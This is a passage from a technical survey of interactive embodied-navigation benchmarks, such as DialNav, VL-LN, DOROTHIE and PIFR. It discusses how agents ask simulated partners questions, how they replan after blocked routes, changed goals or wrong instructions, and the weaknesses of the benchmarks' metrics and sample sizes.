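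Live versions of the task don't give the agent a recorded human dialogue. DialFRED, CoIN, DialNav and VL-LN all let the agent ask questions during the episode, and *DialNav* also counts the turns and measures how accurately the guide locates the navigator. Han and colleagues ran CVDN with live dialogue between programs. In unseen validation buildings, their agents made 15.7 m of progress, the best live result and about 54% of the 29.3 m that the shortest path would have given. Two earlier systems, RMM and SCoA, made 5.6 m and 11.2 m. On recorded histories in the same kind of buildings, VLN-AIEP reaches about 81% of the progress people made. People rarely take the shortest path, so the agents using recorded histories would score somewhat lower if measured against it. Part of the remaining gap is probably due to live agents having to ask, answer and recover without a recorded human dialogue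 to follow.

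## Can an agent's own questions be tested?

Recorded conversations, such as those in CVDN, contain replies only to the questions people asked at the time. If an agent asks "Is the room upstairs?", a recorded reply to someone else's question about turning left is useless. A benchmark that tests an agent's own questions therefore needs a partner who can answer them as the agent asks them.

Comparing the agent's question with the recorded one would not work either, because people in the same situation ask different things. In *DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022), two workers each picked the most useful question for the same household task. Their agreement was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark therefore has to judge a question by how much the answer helps.

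Human partners would have to be available for every test run, so the main benchmarks use programs:

| Benchmark | What answers the agent | What it knows | What it can tell the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialFRED | rules that fill in sentence templates | the exact state of the room | where an object is, what it looks like, which way to turn |
| CoIN | a vision-language model | a picture of the target | whatever the picture shows |
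| DialNav | trained models acting as a remote guide | the house and the goal, but not the agent's position | a route from where it thinks the agent is |
| VL-LN | GPT-4o combined with rules | the house, the target and the agent's position | the target's features, the next 4 m of the route, and whether the agent has found it |

### Answers from templates and from a picture

DialFRED splits ALFRED's household chores into short tasks such as opening a microwave. The agent can ask three kinds of question, but it outputs only the type of question and the object, not the wording. A program then looks up the answer in the simulator and puts it into a sentence, for example "The fork is behind you on the countertop." Gao and colleagues, who created DialFRED, call this program a "crude 'simulated' human user".

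They also collected 53,000 questions and answers from people. Each worker chose a question, watched a video of the task being done, and then answered their own question, so none of these exchanges were between two people.

The agent learns when to ask from a system of rewards. It gets 1 point for completing the task and loses 0.05 for each question, 0.01 for each step and 0.1 for a question that the program cannot answer. If the number of steps stays the same, a question pays off when it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. These are the results in unseen rooms:

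| When the agent asks | Success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.3% | 0 |
| A random type of question, at the start | 27.9% | 0.81 |
| Every possible question, at the start | 32.0% | 3.24 |
| When it has learned to, at the start only | 32.7% | 0.37 |
| When it has learned to, every five steps | 33.6% | 0.71 |
| When it has learned to, after every step, with smaller penalties | 34.7% | 21.39 |

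The last agent has the highest success rate. It beat the agent above it by 1.1 points, or about 15 of the 1,363 test tasks, but asked 30 times as many questions.

Gao and colleagues also tested a less helpful partner that left half of the questions about location unanswered. Location questions fell from 65% to 47% of the agent's questions, while direction questions rose from 21% to 38%. The success rate dropped only from 33.6% to 32.2%.

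*Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) presents CoIN, in which the agent words its own questions. The agent receives a request such as "Find the picture" in a house with about five other objects of the same kind, and must stop within 0.25 m of a spot with a view of the right one. The partner that answers its questions sees only a picture of the target, so it can describe the frame but can't say which floor the picture is on. CoIN therefore tests whether an agent can tell similar objects apart, but not whether it can ask for directions.

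The paper's own agent explores the house with an existing search method and asks about objects that might be the target. It succeeded in 6.67% of episodes with unfamiliar kinds of object, while the search method alone never succeeded. Part of the gain comes from the agent's extra checks on what it sees. In a separate experiment, the full agent succeeded in 14.47% of episodes and asked 1.68 questions on average. Without those checks and its rule for skipping unlikely objects, it succeeded in 9.21% and asked 3.57.

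CoIN counts questions only in successful episodes. An agent could therefore ask a question at every turn in the episodes it fails, and its score would not change.

Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on CoIN, later criticised it in *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy*. They write that its simulated answers can differ from run to run, an episode can take up to five minutes, and a low score doesn't show whether the agent asked badly or navigated badly. Their replacement, QAsk-Nav, tests the agent's questioning separately, without any movement. The agent reads a description of the target and sees a series of images, more than four on average. Each image shows either the target or a similar object, made with an image-editing program by changing details such as colour. The agent must accept each image, reject it or ask a question, and one wrong decision ends the episode.

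The target always comes last in each series, so an agent that rejects everything would get most of its decisions right. Zorzi and colleagues therefore also report how often the agent gets the whole series right, which would be 0% for that strategy. The test is fast, and every agent sees the same images. But it leaves out the decision to ask for directions, which can only be tested while the agent is navigating.

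### A guide who must find the agent

In DialNav, the partner doesn't know where the agent is. The *DialNav* paper (2025) includes RAIN, a dataset of 2,231 episodes in which two people worked together. As in CVDN, the navigator moved between camera positions and had only a hint about the goal room. The guide had a plan of the whole house and had to click on the navigator's likely position. The software then showed the guide the shortest route from that point to the goal.

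Navigators had to describe their surroundings to get a useful answer, and they did so in 97% of the first exchanges the researchers analysed. Questions averaged 28 words and answers 42, and most pairs needed only one or two exchanges.

In the test, programs play both roles. On the navigator's side, separate models decide when to ask, write the question and choose the next move. On the guide's side, one model estimates the navigator's position and another writes directions. The success rates, averaged over five runs, were:

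| Setting | Seen houses | Unseen houses, validation | Unseen houses, final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dialogue | 18.2% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Dialogue | 27.0% | 13.9% | 11.9% |
| Dialogue, guide given the true position | 31.4% | 19.8% | 17.3% |

Talking did not help in unseen houses. Success fell from 15.4% to 13.9%, but that is a difference of about four of the 276 episodes, so it is weak evidence that talking did harm. The guide's estimate of the navigator's position was off by 21.9 m on average, and the shortest routes in the dataset average only about 31 m, so many directions must have started from the wrong room. Giving the guide the true position raised success by about six points.

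The researchers also scored how fluent the messages were, but fluency is a poor measure of whether a message is useful. Using a general vision-language model to write the questions raised their fluency from 4.7 to 9.0 out of 10, while success in seen houses rose only from 27.0% to 27.3%. Using the language model Llama to write the answers raised their fluency from 6.8 to 9.0, but success fell to 22.2%. Llama also did the scoring, so the fluency scores may be biased towards its own style.

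### What RAINbow changed

RAIN cost about $7,500 to collect, and the researchers suspected that its small size explained the weak results in unseen houses. In June 2026, Han and colleagues released RAINbow, a set of 238,000 synthetic training episodes. Each episode joins two to four routes from Room-to-Room, RxR and CVDN into one longer trip. At each join, a model's description of the view became the navigator's question, and the human-written directions for the next stretch became the guide's answer. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each pair as conversation, for about $400 in total.

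In a tenth of the episodes, they added mistakes, such as a guide who misjudges the navigator's position. They also changed how the navigator trains, so that it practises recovering from its own wrong turns, and gave the guide a better model for estimating position. The results were:

| Training | Seen houses | Unseen houses | Questions per episode, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 method, run again | 30.77% | 14.52% | 5.61 |
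| New method, human episodes only | 37.36% | 23.24% | 8.85 |
| New method, with RAINbow | 58.24% | 29.05% | 11.08 |

In unseen houses, the new method added 8.7 points without synthetic data, and RAINbow added another 5.8. In seen houses, RAINbow accounted for most of the gain. These percentages are consistent with 91 seen and 241 unseen episodes, but the 2025 paper lists 111 and 276. This difference may partly explain why the repeated baseline differs from the original result.

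The better agent also asks far more questions, about 11 over 21 steps in unseen houses, or roughly one every two steps. If each answer were the usual 42 words, a human guide would have to write more than 450 words per trip. The agent asks whenever its confidence in its next move falls below 0.9. In unseen houses, raising this threshold above about 0.5 increased the number of questions but not the success rate, so a lower threshold would probably have achieved the same success with fewer questions.

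Han and colleagues also tested the programs with ten people from their own research group. In unseen houses, people reached the goal in 44.0% of episodes when guided by the improved program and 14.3% when guided by the earlier one. The improved navigator reached the goal in only 20.0% of episodes when guided by a person, compared with 29.05% when guided by a program. The percentages from the tests with people are consistent with only about 25 episodes each, but they suggest that the navigator's main weakness is in following answers.

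### Asking for one particular object: VL-LN

VL-LN combines the two kinds of question that CoIN and DialNav test separately. The agent has to find one particular chair among several, and it can ask what the chair looks like, which way to go, and whether the chair it sees is the right one.

Huang and colleagues use GPT-4o to describe the target from a list of its attributes, and rules to answer the agent's other questions. When the agent asks for directions, a program calculates the shortest path and describes the turns in its first 4 m with reference to nearby objects. If the agent asks whether it has found the target, the answer is yes when the target is in the centre of the view and within 3 m.

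The agent that could ask questions succeeded in 20.2% of the 500 test episodes, and a similar agent trained without dialogue in 14.2%, a difference of 30 episodes. Dialogue reduced failed searches by 18, stops at the wrong object of the same kind by 14, and failures to recognise the target by 5, but stops just outside the permitted distance rose by 7.

Even when its questions were answered, the agent did slightly worse than when it got a full description of the target at the start and no answers (21.8%). The training data may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues created it with a scripted agent that asks about appearance at the start and asks for directions when it picks the direction closest to the target. The script uses the target's location, so the trained agent learns to imitate timing that depends on information it doesn't have.

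*Mean Success Progress* (MSP) measures how much the questions help. Run the same agent with no questions allowed, then with a limit of one, two and so on up to n. With s₀ for the success rate without questions and sᵢ for the rate with a limit of i:

MSP = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − s₀), for i from 1 to n

Huang and colleagues set n to 5:

| Questions allowed | Success | Gain over none | Questions asked on average |
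|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4% | | 0 |
| 1 | 15.8% | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 18.6% | 3.2 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 2.6 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 18.2% | 2.8 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 20.2% | 4.8 | 1.76 |

The gains total 13.8, and dividing by five gives 2.76. The first question adds little because the agent usually uses it to ask what the target looks like and then can't ask for directions.

MSP is higher when an agent benefits from its first few questions. If this agent had reached 20.2% with a single question and stayed there, its MSP would be 4.8. But MSP measures only improvement over the agent's performance without questions. Another agent that finds 50% of objects without help and 52% with any number of questions would have an MSP of 2, lower than this agent's, although it finds far more objects. MSP also depends on small differences, since a change of 0.4 points is only two episodes.

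It also measures the limit on questions, not how many the agent asks. Raising the limit from two to five led the agent to ask only 0.13 more questions per episode, so most of the 1.6-point rise in success could be chance.

*Ask When It Pays* (2026) sets a task in which asking questions counts against the agent. A language model decides where to go and when to question its partner, and a separate module carries out the movement.

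The best VL-LN result here comes from the agent in *SAIN* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which makes better use of the answers by storing each one on a map. It turns a description of the target into a list of facts to check objects against, uses directions to mark a corridor to explore, and labels an object as rejected after a "no" so that it doesn't go back to it. It succeeded in 25.4% of episodes without any training on VL-LN. It also uses different software for mapping and recognising objects, so its 5.2-point gain over Huang and colleagues' agent can't all be credited to the stored answers.

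### Can a program stand in for a person?

Taioli and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both checked their simulated partners against people. In CoIN, 20 volunteers answered the agent's questions in 40 episodes, and the agent succeeded in 42.5% of them, exactly the same as with the simulated partner. The agent asked 1.29 questions with people and 1.10 with the program. Huang and colleagues went further by using people in both roles, on 100 episodes:

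| Who searches | Who answers | Success | Questions on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 93% | 2.04 |
| Person | GPT-4o and rules | 91% | 9.72 |
| Trained agent | Person | 16% | 1.54 |
| Trained agent | GPT-4o and rules | 17% | 1.66 |

Huang and colleagues conclude from the 16% and 17% that the program is good enough for evaluation. But with 100 episodes, chance could hide a difference of about ten points. The agent is also a poor test of the program, because it asks fewer than two questions and fails most of the time even when a person answers.

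People make much better use of the answers. They needed almost five times as many questions with the program as with another person. Huang and colleagues say this is because the program couldn't answer some questions, and because people tend to ask an AI system for extra confirmation, even after they have found the target.

VL-LN's standard test allows five questions, but human searchers needed nearly ten with the same program. An agent that improved enough to search and ask like a person could therefore run out of questions, and its MSP would partly reflect the program's limits. The human result also shows that the target can nearly always be found, so the agents' low scores are not due to impossible episodes.

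Research on simulated customers gives more reason for caution. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer requests, and found that success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Agents did worse with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were also a poorer substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

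*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) is a larger comparison on the same benchmark, with 451 people and 31 simulated users. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of how closely a user's behaviour and feedback resemble those of real people, while people scored 92.7.

These customers want something and have to explain it, while a navigation partner mainly supplies facts about a building. A navigation partner may be easier to simulate, since rules can supply those facts correctly. But the nine-point spread is larger than the six-point gain from dialogue in VL-LN, so it would be worth running VL-LN with several models as the partner. Rerunning a sample with people as searchers would show whether they still have to ask extra questions with a new partner.

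### When the answer gives away the goal

The largest reported gains from asking come from a partner that gives the most information. In *Talk2Escape* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a program watches an agent that is following ordinary route directions and steps in when the agent seems lost. A language model then describes the agent's surroundings and asks for help. The simulated partner replies with the direction and distance to the goal, for example 40 degrees to the left and 7 m away.

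This reply is calculated from the agent's true position and the goal, and the wording of the question doesn't affect it. The question "help" would get the same answer, so the test can't show whether the agent asks good questions.

The timing of the questions also relies on information that a real robot would lack. Li and colleagues compared several rules for when to ask, on 100 episodes of the continuous version of Room-to-Room:

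| When help arrives | Success | Share of steps with help |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 48.8% | 0% |
| When the agent keeps returning to the same spot | 57.0% | 4.7% |
| Every five steps | 63.0% | 10.2% |
| When the agent is getting farther from the goal | 66.0% | 15.0% |
| In either of the two situations above that signal trouble | 54.0% | 23.1% |
| When a person decides | 74.5% | 9.8% |

The best automatic rule for when to ask needs the true distance to the goal, which an agent looking for that goal doesn't have. Without it, the best result is 63.0%, from asking at fixed intervals. When two rules were combined, the result dropped to 54.0%. Li and colleagues believe that too much help disrupts the agent, which may be right, but 100 episodes are too few to be sure. Their main results table gives 72.0% as the success rate and 66.0% as oracle success. The two figures must be swapped, because an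 agent can't stop at a goal it never came near.

The same method raised one agent's success rate on VLNVerse from 19.3% to 84.6%, close to the 86.0% that people achieved with no help. Once the agent knows the direction and distance to the goal, it no longer needs the route instructions, and the task resembles PointNav. nDTW fell from 60.4% to 51.4% on the Room-to-Room episodes, even though success rose. Li and colleagues attribute this kind of drop to detours during recovery, but an agent that stops following the described route and heads for the goal would also have a lower nDTW.

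On a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, success rose from 40.0% to 62.0% with the method. In these trials, a human supervisor watched the robot, stopped it when it went wrong and told it what to do. This is good evidence that spoken corrections help a real robot, but the robot didn't decide when to ask. The supervisors saw separate still images and sometimes struggled to work out which way the robot was facing, a problem the simulated partner never has.

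### What remains unscored

In all of these tests, dialogue is mainly a way for the agent to get information. In DialFRED, CoIN, DialNav and VL-LN, the agent starts every exchange and the partner only answers, so a person who sees the robot heading for the wrong chair can't call out. In CoIN and VL-LN, asking is also one of the agent's actions, so it can't talk while it moves, and the tests can't measure how it handles an interruption.

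The agent may say that a door is locked or that it turned back because the hallway was a dead end, but no score depends on whether this is true or useful. *Ask to Evolve* (2026) describes an agent that can ask for clarification, directions, or help with an obstacle. VL-LN's partner sorts every question into one of three types, none of which covers a blocked path.

Agents also rarely have a reason to question what they are told. CoIN assumes that the user knows every detail of the target and answers truthfully, and VL-LN's partner has complete information about the house. DialNav's guide is often wrong, so the navigator would have good reason to say that the directions don't match what it sees. People in RAIN questioned their instructions in 13% of exchanges after the first. Guides also asked questions in 15% of first exchanges, such as whether the navigator could see a swimming pool.

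In Han and colleagues' DialNav test, the model that writes the navigator's questions receives only the current view, so it can't refer to the guide's last answer, although 46% of the later exchanges between people depended on what they had said before. The model that writes the guide's answers receives only images of the route ahead, so it gives directions even when the navigator asks whether it has reached the goal room.

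Han and colleagues describe one episode in which the guide misjudged the navigator's position and gave directions that didn't fit. The navigator found the goal anyway, and the episode counted as a success. The success rate would have been the same if the navigator had noticed the mistake and told the guide.

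## What happens when the goal or the route changes on the way?

In DialNav and VL-LN, the goal stays in the same place from the first step to the last, and so do the doors and the furniture. Passengers change their minds, however, and hallways fill up with suitcases. Replanning means changing the goal or the route during an episode because the task or the world has changed. Researchers have built tests around four causes:

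| Cause | Example | How the agent can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked route | a suitcase fills the hallway that the instruction names | it sees the suitcase |
| Changed goal | the passenger now wants a different shop | the passenger says so |
| Wrong instruction | someone says "left" and means "right" | the expected landmarks do not appear |
| Moving person | someone steps out of a doorway | it sees the person, often with little time to react |

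The agent is normally told in words that its goal has changed. When an instruction is wrong, the error is in the words themselves. In the other two cases, the agent has to see the change, and language helps only if the agent can report it or ask what to do. Language helps least with a moving person, since a pause or a sidestep is usually enough.

Most benchmarks can't test how an agent responds when the goal or the route changes on the way. Ma and colleagues point out that in most simulators, only the agent can change the world. A Room-to-Room agent also receives its whole instruction before the first move. It may have to correct its own mistakes, but nothing outside it gives it a reason to change its plan.

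### A simulator with two hidden operators

Ma and colleagues built DOROTHIE to create changes to the goal or route during a drive. It runs on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and uses the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which participants believe they are talking to a machine while a hidden researcher operates it. DOROTHIE has two hidden researchers. The "Co-Wizard" drives the car and talks to the participant, and the "Ad-Wizard" (short for adversarial) creates the problems.

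Each participant received a story about visiting two to six places, for example to pick up things at two shops and then take them to a friend's new house. The Co-Wizard could not see this list of places and had a map that left out some of them, such as the friend's house. The participant and the Co-Wizard therefore had to talk even when nothing went wrong.

The Ad-Wizard could change the weather and lighting, add traffic, put up roadblocks, and add, remove or swap destinations. The participant received any new destination by text message and then had to explain the change to the car. Fog or darkness alone requires the car to adapt but not to replan.

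The SDN dataset comes from 183 sessions with 40 participants and contains 8,415 utterances, 9,448 driving actions and 18.7 hours of control signals. An average session lasted about six minutes and contained 46 utterances. Annotators labelled what each part of an utterance did (instruct, check or acknowledge, for instance) and which street, landmark or action it concerned. Their agreement on what each part did was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

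The labels show that people used language differently depending on what changed. When the environment changed, the Co-Wizard more often described the situation and asked for help. When the task changed, the participants gave more instructions and mentioned landmarks more often, and the Co-Wizard confirmed more often.

### A changed goal in the recordings

In one annotated session, the passenger asks for a U-turn to a 7-Eleven. The Co-Wizard doesn't think this is possible, so the two agree to go to Ikea first. After 48 seconds, the Ad-Wizard messages the passenger that Ikea is closed.

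The passenger doesn't mention this to the car, and instead asks for a left turn, a U-turn, then a right turn. The Co-Wizard goes along with these requests, then asks, "but are we still going to ikea?" The passenger says no and asks for the 7-Eleven. The Co-Wizard never saw the message, and presumably asked because the directions no longer led to Ikea.

In another session, the car is heading to the passenger's aunt's house when a message says the passenger left a bag at KFC. They drive back for it and then have to resume the earlier trip. The passenger asks whether the car remembers where the aunt lives, and the Co-Wizard gives the street corner.

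### What SDN's tests score

SDN has three tests, all teacher-forced, in which a model predicts the type of the passenger's utterance, the type of the car's reply, and the next driving action.

In the Ikea exchange, the correct reply is "check", with Ikea as the landmark and "ongoing" as its status. The tests take the moment to speak from the recording, and they don't score the wording or the control signals. They also leave out changes of speed and headlights, so they don't measure the adaptation to fog and darkness that the Ad-Wizard's weather was meant to prompt.

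Their own model, TOTO, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It takes in the dialogue, the earlier actions, recent images, the objects in view and a map. These are its scores in seen towns, together with the scores after the researchers removed an input and those of two simpler models:

| Model | Type of passenger's utterance | Type of reply | Next action | Next action and angle |
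|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOTO | 40.9% | 29.2% | 41.2% | 36.0% |
| TOTO without earlier actions | 30.5% | 23.5% | 27.6% | 24.6% |
| TOTO without earlier images | 41.9% | 29.1% | 42.0% | 36.1% |
| TOTO without the map | 42.6% | 29.3% | 44.6% | 39.1% |
| Object detector only | 31.5% | 24.4% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Language model trained on SDN, text only | 66.8% | 52.7% | 32.4% | 16.2% |

Removing the earlier images or the map did not lower TOTO's scores, and the small increases are within the variation between training runs. A person would struggle to find a way around a roadblock without a map. Ma and colleagues conclude that a model trained end to end may be unreliable at planning over a map. The test may also require little planning, because each question concerns only the next action and the true earlier actions give strong hints about it. Removing those actions lowered TOTO's score by almost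 14 points.

The object detector scores the same with and without the angle, as it would if it always chose one common action that needs no angle. If it does, TOTO's 41.2% is only about ten points better than always choosing that action.

TOTO did slightly better in the unseen town (45.8% on the next action), which Ma and colleagues partly explain by that town's smaller size and simpler layout.

All these scores are averages over every decision point, including the many where nothing unexpected had happened, so they don't show how well a model performs after a roadblock or a new message. Ma and colleagues had already sorted the conversations by type of disruption to study how people behaved, so they could have reported the models' scores the same way.

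Recordings are also limited because they show only one outcome per scene. *Cartender* (2026), a paper on driving models, argues that a model that ignores its instructions can therefore fit the data as well as one that obeys them whatever the scene. Its test changes the instruction, keeps the recorded images the same, and checks whether the model's planned behaviour changes. This shows whether the instruction has an effect, but the test isn't closed-loop.

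### Letting the model drive

A team that included Ma later tested a larger model on SDN and then had it drive. The model, DriVLMe (Huang, Sansom and colleagues, 2024), combines a seven-billion-parameter language model with video input and a route planner. When the model names a landmark, the planner returns the turns on the shortest route there.

In seen towns, DriVLMe predicted the next action correctly 70.4% of the time, against 41.2% for TOTO. Its accuracy fell to 57.6% without the planner and to 60.3% without video. The map was therefore useful once the planner, a conventional program, had turned it into a list of turns.

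DriVLMe scored 61.4% at choosing the type of reply, about nine points above the best comparison, the text-only language model from the original SDN paper (52.7%). The gain looks larger in DriVLMe's paper, which gives 40.9% for TOTO, but that is TOTO's score for understanding the passenger. TOTO's score for replies is 29.2%. DriVLMe also writes its replies as sentences, which the researchers score by similarity to the recorded replies.

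In 20 closed-loop sessions in CARLA, people told DriVLMe where to go. The sessions included sudden bad weather, obstacles in the road and changes of destination. A conventional program turned the model's chosen actions into steering and throttle. The car reached the final goal in six of the 20 sessions, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

In the successful sessions, the passenger gave one distant goal or changed the goal only once. In another session, the passenger switched from a petrol station to a KFC, and the model got a new route from its planner and followed it. But it failed to stop when the car in front did, and later stalled at the last junction. In other cases it lost track of an earlier destination, or treated a detail about the route as an instruction to abandon the destination. It never started a conversation, so it could not have asked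 whether the passenger still wanted to go to an earlier destination, such as Ikea.

Each decision took about five seconds. The simulator could wait that long, but real traffic would not. Newer models may be faster. The pilot is small, but it tests closed-loop replanning in response to language. The researchers don't say how many of the 20 sessions included a change of goal, so the success rate for those sessions is unknown.

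### A blocked path and an unchanged instruction

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Beyond Instructions*, studied blocked routes without dialogue. Their dataset, R2R-UNO, uses the Room-to-Room instructions and photographs but removes one, two or three connections from the route the instruction describes. They removed a connection only if the agent could still reach the goal another way. An image generator painted an obstacle, such as a suitcase, a sofa or a dog, into the photographs on either side of the removed connection.

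The test is closed-loop because the agent moves and has to find its own detour when it discovers an obstacle on the way. Language doesn't cause the replanning, since the instruction stays the same and nobody mentions the obstacle. The world doesn't change during the episode either, because the obstacle is there from the start.

HAMT and DUET are two graph agents, and DUET also keeps a map of the places it has passed. These are their success rates in unseen buildings:

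| Agent and training | No block | One block | Two blocks | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMT, usual training | 65% | 34% | 22% | 16% |
| DUET, usual training | 72% | 44% | 31% | 23% |
| DUET, blocked routes added | 65% | 65% | 63% | 60% |
| DUET, the researchers' method | 72% | 67% | 65% | 63% |

DUET scored 28 points lower when a single connection was missing. It recovered most of this loss after training on blocked routes, but simply mixing them into its training also made it take unnecessary detours and score seven points lower on the original routes. The researchers' own method adds blocked routes gradually and lets the agent mark the unreachable position on its map so that it can look for another way there.

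DUET also did better when the photographs showed the obstacle. With one connection blocked, it succeeded in 68.5% of episodes when the obstacle was visible, and in 60.5% when the connection was removed but the photographs were unchanged.

As in Room-to-Room, the simulator doesn't offer blocked moves. The researchers chose this setting to test how agents search for a detour, without also testing how they drive around an object.

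### Wrong instructions

People also give wrong directions. Roh, Paxton and colleagues considered this in *Conditional Driving from Natural Language Instructions* (2019), using CDNLI, a driving benchmark from Ma and colleagues' table. The car gets spoken-style instructions such as "take the second left" and outputs steering and throttle in CARLA. It has to complete the whole instruction in a closed-loop test.

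The upper level of the model reads the instruction and picks one of four manoeuvres: turning left, turning right, going straight on or following the lane. The lower level drives until it detects that the manoeuvre is complete. Most of the difficulty was in seeing the road. In an unseen town, the car succeeded in 97.0% of episodes when the simulator supplied an exact outline of the road, 92.6% when another program estimated the outline, and 61.3% with ordinary colour images.

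In an interactive experiment, people spoke at random moments and gave the car misleading instructions, such as to turn left where there was no left turn. Roh and colleagues report that the car coped with both by choosing only manoeuvres it had learned to carry out safely, and by finishing a turn before acting on a new instruction. Here words do change the car's course, although Ma and colleagues' table doesn't count CDNLI as replanning. The car can't reply, so a passenger whose instruction it ignores gets no explanation.

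R2RIE-CE measures the effect of such errors indoors. In *Mind the Error!*, Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024) replaced words in instructions from the continuous version of Room-to-Room with plausible mistakes. They swapped "left" for "right", a room for one that is often next to it, or an object for another often found in the same room. They ran BEVBert, a leading agent at the time, on the correct and incorrect versions. They also trained a detector to compare each instruction with what the agent saw. The detector's score is the chance that it rates a wrong instruction as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

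| Error | Relative fall in success | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 18.6% | 0.58 |
| Room | 6.7% | 0.80 |
| Object | 8.5% | 0.74 |
| Room and object | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| All three | 30.6% | 0.94 |

Of the single errors, a wrong direction did the most damage and was the hardest to detect. The detector also flagged 25 of the 1,839 original instructions in the standard dataset as suspicious, and eight of those were wrong.

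A fall in success is hard to interpret here, because an agent that obeys "left" when the speaker meant "right" will end up in the wrong place. LAW2, the set of paired instructions described earlier, treats a change of behaviour after such a swap as evidence of understanding, while R2RIE-CE treats the failure as a weakness. Each interpretation is right in some cases. If nothing on the way contradicts the instruction, the agent can't tell that it is wrong. But if the instruction says to turn at a big clock and no clock appears, the agent has a reason to stop and reconsider.

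The navigation test in R2RIE-CE is closed-loop, and its instructions create the need to replan, but the agent never receives a correction. The error detector runs only after the episode ends, too late to help. *I2EDL* (2024) runs detection during the episode. When its agent suspects an error, it asks the user about the words in question, which works better than asking at random moments.

### Moving people

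*Human-Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) added moving people to the Room-to-Room buildings but kept the jumps between camera positions. *HA-VLN 2.0* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added a continuous version of the benchmark with steps of 0.25 m. It has 910 animated people in 90 buildings, and 16,844 instructions that mention what people are doing, such as avoiding a couple who are chatting near the bar.

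The agent BEVBert succeeded in 37% of episodes in the ordinary continuous version, and in 29% when Dong and colleagues trained and tested it with people in the rooms but the same instructions. With the new instructions, which average 112 words instead of 27, it succeeded in 21%. These drops may overstate the added difficulty, because the researchers count an episode as a success only if the agent also avoids obstacles well.

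Their experiments with step size show that long fixed steps can hide collisions. When BEVBert's forward step grew from 0.25 m to 1 m, its collision rate fell from 55% to 26%, and its success rate rose from 21% to 26%. But the simulator checked for collisions only at the end of each step, so an agent with long steps could pass straight through a person. When the researchers checked every 0.25 m instead, success with 1 m steps dropped to almost zero.

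Both versions of HA-VLN are closed-loop, but language doesn't prompt the agent to replan. The instruction mentions people in advance, and the agent gets no new instructions when someone walks into its path. The scores measure arrivals and collisions, so they don't distinguish an agent that found another route from one with lucky timing.

Dong and colleagues also ran a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot in four indoor spaces where two to four volunteers were walking about. The robot coped in moderately busy rooms but had trouble in narrow corridors or when several people suddenly came together.

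### Interruptions and new requests

PIFR, a benchmark introduced in *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026), gives the agent a sequence of goals, inserts other goals partway through, and then requires the agent to return to the original sequence. An episode may have one interruption, two separate interruptions, or a second that interrupts the first. The benchmark's 80,417 episodes combine goals from existing datasets, including GOAT-Bench.

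In this closed-loop test, the agent resumes the original task from wherever the inserted task left it. The plan changes because of new instructions, although some goals are given as photographs instead of words. Liu and colleagues score the first goal after an interruption and the first goal after a return separately from the overall success rate. With open-ended object names and one interruption, their own method had a higher overall success rate than MTU3D, an existing agent (51.7% against 49.6%), but MTU3D did better on the first goal after returning to the original task (56.1% against 49.0%).

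Some of the more striking results come from few episodes. In one version, where a second interruption occurs during the first, the agent succeeded on 1.9% of its returns to the inner task and 24.5% of its returns to the outer one. These percentages are consistent with 1 and 13 successes in just 53 episodes.

PIFR also makes it easier to resume a task by repeating the instruction for the next unfinished goal. The agent doesn't have to remember what it was doing, unlike the Co-Wizard, who had to recall where the aunt lived. On the GOAT-Bench goals with one interruption, MTU3D succeeded on 61.1% of the returns and 47.4% of the first inserted goals, perhaps because it had seen more of the house by the time it returned. The results don't include the same goals without an interruption, so we can't tell how much the interruption itself reduces success.

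PIFR only adds tasks, so it doesn't test revisions like the one made by the passenger who gave up on Ikea. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) covers a wider range of changes, but it tests agents that carry out tasks on websites, not robots. Its users may add to a request, revise it or withdraw part of it while the agent is working. The same three changes would suit a navigation test.

*SafeDriveVLA* (2026) introduces CARLA-F, a simulated driving test in which a written instruction is the only information about where to go. Where several manoeuvres are possible, the model receives an instruction for one of them, so a model that follows whatever the scene suggests will often go the wrong way. This tests whether the model takes its route from the instruction, but not whether it can change course, because the instruction doesn't replace an earlier route.

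A spoken change raises a timing problem that these written instructions avoid. The survey *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "commitment boundary", the point at which a provisional understanding of speech becomes a plan or an action. A system may start to act before the speaker has finished, and then the correction comes too late. The survey therefore distinguishes whether someone has stopped speaking from whether the system has heard enough to act.

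CDNLI and PIFR both use a fixed rule for when to act on a new instruction. In CDNLI the car finishes its manoeuvre first, and in PIFR the agent finishes its current goal before starting the inserted one. Finishing a turn at a junction is sensible, but under PIFR's rule a robot on its way to the refrigerator would go all the way there before responding to an urgent request.
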